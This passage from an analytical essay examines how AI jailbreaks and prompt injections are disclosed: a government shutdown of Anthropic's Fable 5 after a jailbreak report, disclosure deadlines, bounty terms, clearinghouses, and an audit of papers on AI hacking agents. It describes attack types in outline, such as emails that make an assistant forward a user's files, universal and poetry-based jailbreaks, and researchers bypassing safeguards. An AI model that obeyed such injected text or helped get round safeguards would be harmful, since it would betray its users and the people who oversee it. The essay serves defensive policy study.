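The order did not restrict Amazon's report. Amazon could have published it, and Moussouris described its contents in a blog post three days later. But the order did interfere with research, because anyone outside Anthropic who wanted to repeat Amazon's test on Fable 5, or look for a worse jailbreak, had to wait 18 days. Foreign researchers lost access as a direct effect of the order, and Americans lost it because of how Anthropic responded.

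A researcher now has some reason to fear that reporting a jailbreak could take a product offline. If she reports a minor one and the government reacts as it did in June, thousands of security teams may lose a tool they need, so she may decide not to report it. For most researchers this risk is probably small, because they can't raise a finding with the treasury secretary. The British institute's announcement suggests as much. The institute publicly announced a jailbreak that was arguably more serious than Amazon's, but Anthropic and officials connected the shutdown with Amazon's report.

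Anthropic has since said that it will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse set up under an executive order of June 2. Anyone who privately reports a serious jailbreak to the company should therefore expect the government to hear of it. The researcher can reduce the chance of a misunderstanding by testing the same task on weaker models and including the results in the report. Anthropic ran such tests only after the dispute had begun, when officials had already heard that Fable 5 was unsafe.

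If a report can shut down a product, a company has more reason to discourage people from looking for flaws, to call their findings minor or to keep them private. Anthropic disputed the severity of Amazon's finding, but it had good evidence, so the dispute alone doesn't show that it was trying to suppress anything. But companies also have a reason to respond quickly, even to reports they consider trivial. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

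Since then Anthropic has asked for more reports. It opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also promised to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These steps encourage reporting, but a private program can also give a company more influence over what researchers publish.

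Some harm to research is already visible. Anthropic admits that its new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Moussouris complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defense. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Whether or not that request was related to Fable 5, such limits leave fewer outsiders able to test a model. People who assess disputed findings may also have become more cautious. Axios reported that the administration was describing the security researcher Anthropic had brought in as a "radical Democrat".

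Evidence that researchers have withheld jailbreak reports is much weaker. The experts quoted in June mostly predicted what companies would do. Stamos said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", and others expected developers to remove useful abilities from their models. None of them named anyone who had withheld a finding. They gave these warnings within days of the order, when there had hardly been time for anyone to abandon a project.

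### Moussouris's comparison with Wassenaar

Moussouris compares the order with the Wassenaar controls of 2013, which she helped renegotiate. She argues that in both cases the government tried to restrict attackers and harmed defenders instead. Her experience gives the comparison some authority, but the two measures worked quite differently.

| | Intrusion software controls | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order |
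|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A loosely defined class of tools and know-how, whoever made them | Two named models from one company, but all foreign nationals |
| Notice | A published US proposal in 2015, which never took effect | A 90-minute demand, then a private letter with immediate effect |
| Exemptions | Public-domain material and basic research from the start; vulnerability disclosure from 2017 | None for defensive work at first; listed partners and Anthropic's staff from June 26 |
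| Consultation | Almost 300 public comments on the US proposal | Private talks with Anthropic |
| Correction | Four years to amend the international text, and four more for the US to adopt it | 18 days |

The breadth of the Wassenaar text was worse for researchers than that of the 2026 order, because they had to work out for themselves whether the text covered their emails. The 2026 order put that legal burden on Anthropic. Other developers could not tell whether their models would be controlled next, but a researcher could report a jailbreak without breaking export law.

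The order was worse than the 2015 proposal on notice and consultation. Critics stopped that proposal before it took effect, but in June 2026 the experts could object only after the models had gone offline. In their letter, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had skipped an interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. An emergency can justify acting before consulting the public, but it is harder to see why the government could not give Anthropic the details of the threat when it demanded a shutdown.

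The 2017 changes exempted vulnerability disclosure by anyone, while the letter of June 26 exempted only organizations on a list. An independent researcher therefore could not use Mythos 5 to look for software flaws, even though a large company on the list could use it to find flaws in its own software.

Moussouris's claim that the restrictions did "nothing to impede attackers" is too strong. She predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "within months", which implies they had not yet done so. A short restriction could therefore have denied attackers abilities they could not yet get elsewhere, if the jailbreak gave access to those abilities. The results on weaker models suggest it did not, which is a better argument against the order than the comparison with Wassenaar.

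The government corrected the order far more quickly than the Wassenaar members corrected their text, but its correction gave researchers and companies less protection. After 2017, they could cite a written exemption from the Wassenaar controls. Under Lutnick's letter of June 30, as described in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce may reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

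## Can disclosure deadlines work when a flaw cannot be fully fixed?

A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately gives the company time to respond, but the company may do nothing. Researchers who study ordinary software therefore set a deadline and publish when it passes, whether or not the company has released a patch. This pressure is fair because most companies can meet the deadline. No company can yet patch the general weakness of language models to injected text, so a deadline for fixing it would end in publication whatever the company did.

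### From secrecy to deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, according to its own guide, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Until 2000 it did not publish flaws that companies had left unpatched, but other people did. *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches* (Luening, 2000) reported that some well-known bug hunters gave companies only a few hours' notice, and that forums such as BugTraq openly discussed working exploits. Software makers complained that this helped attackers.

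In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish each flaw after 45 days, patched or not, but not release exploits. A member of its security team called this "a middle-of-the-road decision". *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) proposed a common procedure to the body that writes internet standards. CERT/CC now prefers the term "coordinated disclosure". In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* it explains that "responsible" is too vague and draws attention to who is good or bad.

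CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline. When a researcher sends it a report, it decides whether to take the case. If it does, it contacts the company and starts planning a public note. If the company replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a patch and warns other companies whose products contain the same flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a shorter period if attackers are already using the flaw, and a longer one if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. A company that disputes the finding can have its statement published with the note.

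Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has a stricter version. A company gets 90 days to release a fix. If it does, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. If it doesn't, the team publishes on day 90, unless a patch is due within the next two weeks. In that case the company gets those two weeks, and the team publishes by day 120 at the latest. Google's researchers had previously let companies choose the date for more than a decade (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

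Companies now meet nearly all of Project Zero's deadlines. From February 2015 to July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the two-week extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. Some companies would have acted promptly anyway, so these figures don't show how much the deadline contributed. However, Project Zero reports that one company responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

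### What a deadline assumes

The threat of publication is useful only under certain conditions:

1. Someone owns the flawed product and can change it.
2. The owner can make a fix, and others can test whether it works.
3. The fix can reach the people who use the product.
4. The flaw stays secret until the deadline.

Project Zero argues that publishing unpatched flaws hardly helps attackers, because its reports usually describe one flaw in a chain of several, and building a working attack from one takes considerable skill. It adds that attackers prefer published flaws that need little further work. An attack string needs no further work, so this argument is a reason not to apply Project Zero's policy to attack strings unchanged. In 2000, CERT/CC announced a policy of publishing flaws but withholding exploits. That policy suits attack strings better, although AI systems can now rebuild many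 attacks from a full description.

A report about the hidden instruction in the manager's email can meet all four conditions if it covers one product. The company that makes the assistant can require the manager's approval before the assistant sends mail to a new address. A tester can check the fix by sending the instruction and seeing whether the assistant sends any such mail without approval. Ordinary code enforces the approval requirement, so the result does not depend on how the model reads the email, and the company can update its own servers in a day. A 90-day deadline is reasonable for this flaw.

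Anthropic has a similar flaw in Claude Code, its programming assistant, which is supposed to ask permission before it runs certain commands. In its public bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic says it is working on a broad fix for ways around this check and will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them. Fixing many reported problems at once is sensible, but a deadline would help, because the policy gives no completion date and researchers whose reports are closed as duplicates have little say in when the fix arrives.

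Fixes are harder to distribute when several assistants share a flawed component. Google Project Zero has the same problem with chips and their drivers, because the supplier may finish a patch long before phone makers pass it on. In a trial that began in July 2025, it announces each report within about a week of making it, naming the supplier and product but giving no technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, hopes that companies further down the supply chain will then know to ask for the fix. Project Zero was still adding reports to its public list in November 2026.

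CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises "Don't tease" because, in CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who hears that a feature has a flaw can often find it. For AI products, this danger depends on how specific the announcement is. Attackers already assume that an assistant that reads email may obey injected text, but they learn where to start if an announcement names its calendar feature.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company needs to be told. CERT/CC handled such a case in April 2025 and published the note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. In a statement attached to the note, the Chinese developer DeepSeek promised to "continue to improve the model's security protection capabilities". That is a reasonable promise, but nobody could test whether DeepSeek had kept it.

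A company that can filter a model on its own servers doesn't need the extra 30 days, and attackers can't take the filter apart to learn what it blocks, as they do with patches. Neither advantage applies to open-weight models.

The general weakness to prompt injection meets almost none of these conditions. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says the security company reported prompt injection to OpenAI on May 3, 2022. OpenAI had no quick fix for its GPT-3 model, and the weakness was still there months later when other researchers found it and discussed it widely on Twitter. A 90-day deadline would have expired on August 1 without a patch, and no extension would have been long enough. Publication that day would still have warned people building products on GPT-3, and it could have led some of them to limit what those products could do.

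CERT/CC staff had anticipated some of these problems. Spring and Householder (2021) considered what would happen, at each stage from discovery to response, if machine learning flaws were given the same kind of catalogue numbers as software flaws. They found that academics knew the flaws of these algorithms well but had no clear way to communicate with people outside their field.

### How much of an attack a company can block

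Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organization FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it hears about it. They add that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

This seems possible because a jailbreak has to end in an answer that the company wants to withhold, so a filter can look for that answer however the user asked for it. In a challenge that Anthropic ran through the bounty company HackerOne, 339 participants tried to get past its defenses in more than 300,000 chats. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams won money, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. Strong defenses made such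 jailbreaks rare but did not eliminate them.

A filter has less evidence for detecting an injection because the same action can be harmful or routine depending on who requested it, such as forwarding a contract at the prompting of a stranger's email rather than the manager. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two filters on such emails, and both did about as well as guessing.

Jailbreaks for hacking fall in between, because code that triggers a flaw looks much the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. Anthropic had a stricter classifier ready for Fable 5 less than three weeks after Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak with officials, well within the usual deadlines. But the new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. A company can always meet a deadline by blocking more, so whoever judges the fix should measure how many harmless requests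 it blocks as well as how many attacks it stops.

Fixes also work less well against attacks that differ from the reported example. When Tensor Trust players changed their defenses after a break-in, they gained much less protection against distant rewordings of the attack than against the original text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If so many exist, removing one makes little difference unless the fix also blocks similar ones. 0DIN, a bounty program for AI flaws, retests old attacks on each new model. It claimed that it already held 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 while the model was offline, though it has a commercial interest in such claims. Anthropic evidently expects some jailbreaks to persist, since its draft severity scale allows a higher rating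 when no fix is likely soon.

Confirming a fix takes repeated tests because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose a new filter reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%. A researcher who tries the attack 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95 to the 20th power) of seeing no successes, and might wrongly conclude that the flaw is completely fixed. She would need 59 failures in a row to rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, and that result would apply only to the exact text she tested. A deadline for a jailbreak should therefore come with an agreed test that specifies which variants to try, how many times to try them, and what success rate counts as fixed. Without one, the company could declare the flaw fixed after a few failed attempts while the researcher disputes it because of a single success.

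### Bargury's objection to reporting every injection

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, security researcher Michael Bargury (2025) argues that applying disclosure procedures to individual injections misleads people. He writes, "It's not a bug, it's a design choice." An agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker who takes control of it. If a researcher reports a successful prompt and the company blocks it, another prompt will often work the same day. Customers hear that the company has fixed a vulnerability and feel safer than they are.

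Bargury proposes treating injections like malware. When a new virus appears, security teams share information about it as quickly as they can. They don't report it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, because any general-purpose operating system can run harmful programs. Bargury wants the same openness for injections, partly so that buyers can see vivid examples of what an agent might do and decide how much risk to accept.

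Bargury's point about false reassurance is sound, and Preamble's report supports it. If a company had responded to that report by blocking the example and announcing a fix, its customers would have been worse informed than before. His comparison with malware is weaker. He notes that security teams mostly publish a file's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the virus but can't infect anyone. An injection has no equally useful fingerprint, because changing one word changes the hash and may leave the attack intact. Publishing the text would help defenders recognize more variants, but it would also give the text to attackers. Antivirus companies do exchange live samples with one another, but that is closer to gated release than to posting them online.

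Bargury still wants private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture. If 20 different emails can make the manager's assistant send her files to strangers, the one flaw to report is that the assistant can send files to strangers without her approval. The company can fix that by a deadline. The 20 emails are evidence for the report, and blocking them one by one would achieve much less.

Companies have sometimes taken a similar view of jailbreaks for less principled reasons. In December 2023 the Zero Day Initiative, the program that once ran Pwn2Own for HP, reported a way around ChatGPT's restrictions on describing people in pictures. The Zero Day Initiative says OpenAI replied the same day that this type of flaw was outside its bounty program. When a company declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero treats it as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss, and publishes it. Schoen (2022) counted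 14 such refusals among the team's 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its program therefore weakens its case for asking researchers to keep quiet about them, though the public still has an interest in secrecy if the jailbreak gives access to something dangerous.

### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

Bug bounty programs pay outsiders to report flaws, but most were set up for software. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI* (2026) and found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the forms at CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or soon would, which is what a company facing a disclosure deadline most needs to know.

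The table combines that survey with the account by Barton-Cooper and Gleave and with Anthropic's published terms.

| Channel | What it accepts | Who may report | Who grades | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats, for up to $35,000 | Applicants it accepts | Anthropic, by an internal rubric | No jailbreak, even a fixed one, without its consent |
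| Anthropic's program for hacking-related jailbreaks | Jailbreaks of Fable 5, unpaid | Anyone | Anthropic | Findings, once the two sides have agreed on timing |
| OpenAI's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Jailbreaks on the topics it sets | Applicants it accepts | OpenAI, by an unpublished rubric | Nothing without its consent |
| Google's AI bounty | Three of the four types of prompt attack that Google defines, but not harmful content | Anyone | Google | Disclosure possible |
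| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Model problems, by email, outside its bounty | Anyone | SpaceXAI | No agreement to sign |

Anyone can use a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page to report universal jailbreaks on biological threats, and the company's public bounty policy gives an email address for other jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem at Anthropic when they say that researchers outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that helps with biological or other weapons of mass destruction. However, neither channel comes with a promise to fix anything by a certain date.

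Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* does bind participants to a nondisclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without express permission, they may not disclose details of the classifiers or tell anyone outside the program about any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

The agreement also conflicts with Anthropic's advice elsewhere. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately, and promises never to restrict such reports. On a plain reading of the bounty terms, a participant whose biological jailbreak also works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the position legally ambiguous.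 When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it says it aims to follow the industry's normal disclosure practices, which don't include permanent silence.

The company has some legitimate reasons for confidentiality. It gives participants harmful biology questions and free access to a model to attack, and letting them publish the questions or an unfixed jailbreak would be reckless. Even a fixed jailbreak may be dangerous if variants of it still work. But the confidentiality agreement has no end date, and it leaves every later decision about disclosure to the company, which would prefer not to publicize its failures. A time limit with an exception for dangerous details would protect the public about as well.

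Google has given a different reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its disclosure program. In a statement quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. That is fair for training a model to behave well in general, but less convincing for a single universal jailbreak, which Google might be able to filter within weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools and found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for illegal content. Neither had room to describe a method, and Google warned on the form that it might take no action.

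Reporting a flaw by email can be just as discouraging. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The essay suggests that companies may ignore such reports because a written record could help someone sue them. It cites a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's testimony for a bill that would have limited the company's liability, but neither shows why any particular report went unanswered. A small or badly organized safety team would explain the lack of a substantive reply equally well.

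Bounty programs that require a nondisclosure agreement also lose the people who refuse to sign. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the same essay why anyone would sign one to tell an organization what is wrong with it. Some researchers post their jailbreaks on social media instead. An agreement meant to keep dangerous details private may therefore lead researchers to publish some of them, though nobody has counted how many.

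A researcher who has signed no agreement can set her own deadline, and she should state it in her first email. In its public policies, Anthropic asks her to wait for its written confirmation before publishing but gives no timeline for it. If she publishes earlier, she breaks no nondisclosure agreement but may lose the company's promise not to take legal action.

### One report for every affected company

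Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would check reporters' identities, grade their findings by a common standard, and tell all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would pay the finder from a company-supplied fund, help with publication, and release statistics on how long each company took.

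This would address several current problems. The company would no longer grade reports of its own failures, and it couldn't keep a finding quiet indefinitely. The finder could warn a competitor without asking permission. The statistics might also put some pressure on companies where a deadline can't, since a company that left 30 jailbreaks unfixed for a year would look worse than one that left three.

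The essay covers leaks in less depth. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arguments over who gets included. CERT/CC, by contrast, will share information with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need to be careful, because a working string is short, easy to copy and usable as is. It could reduce the risk by sending each company only the examples that work on its models, as Dziemian and colleagues did after their contest.

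Notifying governments also risks prompting them to act too early. Officials who heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak pushed for a shutdown before anyone outside had compared the model with weaker ones. A good argument for a clearinghouse is that it could make that comparison before alerting officials. But it would have to withhold its warning until its graders had finished, and officials would object to the delay if the jailbreak proved serious.

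Some of the tools for coordinated disclosure already exist. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for standard reports and better coordination, and the same research community released FLARE-AI, a reporting tool, on July 1, 2026. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the tool does not accept. The reporter then fills in six to about 30 fields. FLARE-AI produces a file that other organizations' software can read, suggests recipients based on the model involved, and lets the reporter send the file or download it.

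The tool could save substantial time, since its developers estimate that warning a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. At launch, though, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers who filed real flaws, and fixed what confused them. They leave for future work whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

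CERT/CC is the most important recipient of FLARE-AI reports so far. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the project adviser Lauren McIlvenny says CERT/CC's experts will review the reports, contact affected companies where warranted, and issue catalogue numbers and public notes. A jailbreak reported this way could therefore get an outside coordinator and a deadline, which the companies' own channels lack. FLARE-AI doesn't grade findings or pay for them, and it can't release anyone from a nondisclosure agreement.

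FLARE-AI also makes it easier to share an unfixed flaw too widely. Anthropic's public policy allows finders to tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' services, but asks them not to tell third parties about a flaw in Anthropic's. A reporter who accepts every recipient the tool suggests might also send an unfixed jailbreak to an incident database. The tool sensibly keeps no central copy, but it can't control what the recipients do.

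Two other new bodies sound similar but do different work. According to Inside Privacy, Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse that the White House launched on July 14, 2026, coordinates the repair of software flaws that AI systems help to find. An industry alliance has proposed a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and near misses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that the alliance had more than 120 members, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need those three companies most. They already have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the companies use it.

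### How long a flaw stays secret

An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. CERT/CC warns that companies and researchers can act as if it bound everyone, even though an attacker or another researcher may find the same flaw at any time. AI systems that search for flaws make such rediscovery more likely.

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, told a security mailing list that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. He also worried that AI companies might train their models on confidential reports that people typed into them. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that whether others will soon find a flaw depends on how much it costs to find. A flaw that a small model finds on a home computer will not stay secret for long,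 but one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing might. He thought leaks through training were unlikely to matter within the list's maximum embargo of 14 days, since training a large model takes much longer.

These are opinions from people who handle such reports, and neither man measured how often two people find the same flaw. But a simple calculation shows how much that rate matters. Suppose other people find a flaw at random, on average once every 180 days. The chance that at least one of them finds it during a 90-day embargo is 1 − e^(−90/180), or about 39%. If AI reduces the average to 30 days, the chance rises to 95%. Shortening the embargo to 15 days would bring it back to 39%.

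But a shorter embargo does not produce a faster fix. Dahlman argued that AI has made flaws easier to find but not equally easy to repair, and that dropping embargoes would only interrupt the people doing the repairs. CERT/CC's guidance does little to resolve this conflict, because its policy is to publish especially serious threats sooner, while its advice on timing lists severe impact as a reason to wait.

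The conflict is smaller for jailbreaks, because the company can often add a filter on its own servers within weeks. If someone assembled a jailbreak from public techniques, others will probably do the same soon, so a deadline of two to four weeks would reduce the company's protection only slightly and could still give it time to respond. A universal jailbreak that took a team months of work should have a longer embargo, especially if it gets the model to help with weapons. For prompt injection, the deadline should apply to what the company can change in the product, such as the assistant's permission to send mail. An embargo on the general flaw, that a model may obey a stranger's text, would protect nobody because it has been public since 2022.

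## How do researchers decide what to release and what to withhold?

When an embargo ends, a researcher still has to decide how much of the attack to publish. Many papers include an ethics statement, in which the authors discuss the harm their work could do and what they did about it. This statement is often the only public record of the decision. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers on AI systems that hack into computers. Most of the papers acknowledged that someone could misuse the work, but few reported a concrete step to prevent it.

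### An audit of 54 papers

In each of these 54 papers, a language model runs the attack itself. It looks for weaknesses in a network, tries to exploit one, reads the result and chooses the next step. These programs are not jailbreaks or prompt injections, but the researchers who build them face the same decision about release. The harm from a mistaken release may grow with time, because anyone who has the program can aim it at a new target and give it a better model. Only two of the papers mention that future models could make misuse of their program more dangerous.

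Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in June 2026 and kept 35 of the 215 results. They also screened 186 papers that cite one of two early works and added 19 of them, because many papers in this field appear only as preprints. They kept papers whose main contribution was a working program and left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice and tools that only write exploits.

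They then coded each paper on eleven points, including whether it discussed misuse, whether it released code and whether it advised defenders. Most of the points came from the 2026 rules of six security conferences and the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computer research. Happe coded all the papers, two AI models coded them again, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

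| What the authors reported | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Precautions to protect their own experiment, such as an isolated network | 49 |
| Acknowledging that others could misuse the program | 31 |
| Releasing the code | 21 |
| Printing the attack prompts but not releasing the code | 6 |
| Withholding or restricting the code for security reasons | 4 |
| Nothing about whether the code was available | 23 |
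| At least one concrete precaution against misuse | 8 |

A precaution counted as concrete if the authors reported a flaw or a bypassed safeguard to the company responsible, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general advice, such as keeping systems well configured, raises the number from 8 to 18.

Authors who acknowledged the risk of misuse may have been more likely to act on it, but the evidence is thin. Seven of the 31 papers that acknowledged misuse reported a concrete precaution (23%), compared with one of the other 23 (4%). With so few papers, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. Happe and Cito's statement that the difference "disappears" for concrete precautions is still too strong, because the rate was five times as high among papers that acknowledged misuse. The association is much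 clearer when general advice is also counted (52% against 9%). A firmer result is that 24 of the 31 papers reported no concrete precaution, and 15 of those reported no advice for defenders either.

Papers that discussed misuse were more likely to release their code or prompts. Of the 31 that discussed it, 19 did so (61%), compared with 8 of the other 23 (35%). Researchers who release a hacking program may feel obliged to mention its dangers. Most of those who withheld their code gave no reason, and some may have had a product to sell or code that was too rough to share.

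The audit covers what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did, and Happe and Cito describe missing information as a gap in reporting, not as misconduct. On the most generous reading, code was withheld for safety in all 23 papers that did not mention it, and general advice counts as a precaution, which brings the total with some precaution to 38 of 54. The true share could be anywhere from 15% to 70%, and one more sentence in each paper would have removed most of that uncertainty. Happe and Cito also co-wrote five of the papers they audited, including one of the two early works.

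### Publishing everything, or leaving something out

Publishing everything makes a team's claims easiest to check, because other people can rerun the experiment, look for errors in the success counts and repeat the test on newer models. Abdelnabi and colleagues made most of this possible when they released the prompts from their email contest. But full release also lets developers tune their models to the published prompts.

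MLCommons publishes only some of the prompts in AILuminate, its test of how models respond to ordinary harmful requests. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. Outsiders can use the practice set to judge whether the questions are sensible, but they have to trust MLCommons about the official scores.

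Six of the papers in the audit withheld their code but printed the prompts. Withholding the code is a weak precaution, because AI systems can now rebuild many attack programs from a paper, and complete prompts make that easier. Printing the prompts does at least let readers see exactly what the model was given.

Redacting the prompts and describing the technique in words makes misuse harder, but readers who fail to reproduce a result then can't tell whether the claim was false or their own attempt was flawed. Suppose a paper reports a 60% success rate, and another team writes its own prompts from the description and succeeds 10% of the time. The reported rate may be exaggerated, or the second team may have written worse prompts, and nobody can find out which without the original prompts.

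### The withheld poems

The best-known recent case of redaction is *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), which withheld the poems used in its tests. The paper reported that harmful requests in verse often got past the safeguards of 25 models, with average success rates of 62% for handwritten poems and about 43% for requests converted to verse automatically.

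Members of the group explained their approach to release in a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026). Icaro Lab, which ran the experiments, would not publish the prompts or the models' answers, and it described its template only in outline. Researchers with "a legitimate scientific interest" could ask for more. The lab would consider each request separately and grant access "solely at our discretion".

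Withholding the answers is easy to defend, since a redacted extract is enough to show that a safeguard failed. The case for withholding the poems is weaker, because the paper's title reveals the main idea. A month later, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) took up the technique in a second language and quoted a description in the *Guardian* of the method as open "to any user capable of writing simple verses". Icaro Lab argued in its follow-up that its outline was enough for qualified professionals to reproduce the set-up, but if so, it is probably enough for a capable attacker too.

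Publishing the poems would still have saved attackers some work, because they were known to succeed. In Tensor Trust, players who copied attacks strongly preferred the ones they had seen work. But a skeptical reader most needs those same poems. The higher success rate came from handwritten verse, which depends on the writer's skill, so a second team can't really test it with its own poems. The automatic conversions are better suited to replication, because they used one fixed instruction to turn 1,200 standard test prompts into verse.

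Access on request partly solves this problem, but Icaro Lab, which made the claim, also chooses who may check it. The lab may well be generous, but it published no criteria for granting access, so a critic it refused would have no stated standard to appeal to. An outside body could protect the prompts just as well and decide who sees them. Whoever holds them also has to consider export law, since material with restricted access doesn't count as published.

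### Telling the company, or not bothering

Notifying companies before publishing delays publication and sometimes prevents replication. When a company changes a model on its own servers, nobody outside can run the attack on the old version. A reader who tries the published string and gets a refusal learns that the fix works on that string, but not whether the original success rate was accurate. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping dated records of every test and asking someone independent to repeat a sample of the tests before the fix.

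Notifying a developer doesn't guarantee a fix either. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release and knows people at others. Still, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

Many authors don't notify anyone when they bypass a model's safeguards. In nine of the papers that Happe and Cito examined, the authors deliberately did so to make the model carry out attacks, and none of the nine mentioned reporting this to the model's developer. Three papers did mention contacting developers about dangerous abilities. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see such bypasses as a routine by-product of their work. The field's two early papers already used prompts that kept the model from refusing.

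Telling a company about a jailbreak can be useful even when the technique has been public for years, because the company may not know that it still works on its newest model, or that it works inside a program that runs attacks automatically. It is reasonable to argue that the company already knows about the technique and that one more email adds nothing. But the email takes a few minutes to write, and skipping it doesn't help anyone replicate the work. Authors who consider a report pointless could at least say so in the paper, so that readers know the flaw is probably still open.

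A known technique can also be worth withholding. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark contains only known attacks, taken from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Its developers still keep the selection secret. Anyone could find the same material, but they would have to work out which attacks are worth trying.

### The MLCommons criteria

MLCommons considers four main properties of a weakness before it releases details:

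- **Severity:** how much harm a successful attack could do.
- **Transferability:** whether the attack also works on other systems.
- **Scalability:** how easily someone could repeat it many times or against many targets.
- **Patchability:** whether anyone can fix it, which is hardest for open-weight models.

It also considers wider consequences, and whether a release would only document a weakness or materially reduce the effort, skill or money an attacker needs.

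The criteria have no weights, so two careful people could apply them and disagree. They are still useful because they can support different decisions about different parts of one finding. For example, the email that made the manager's assistant forward her correspondence does serious harm, and mass-mailing it costs almost nothing. The exact string may work only on that assistant, and its maker can fix the flaw, after which the researcher can publish the string at little risk. A template that transfers to other companies' assistants is harder to patch everywhere, so the researcher has good reason to withhold it longer.

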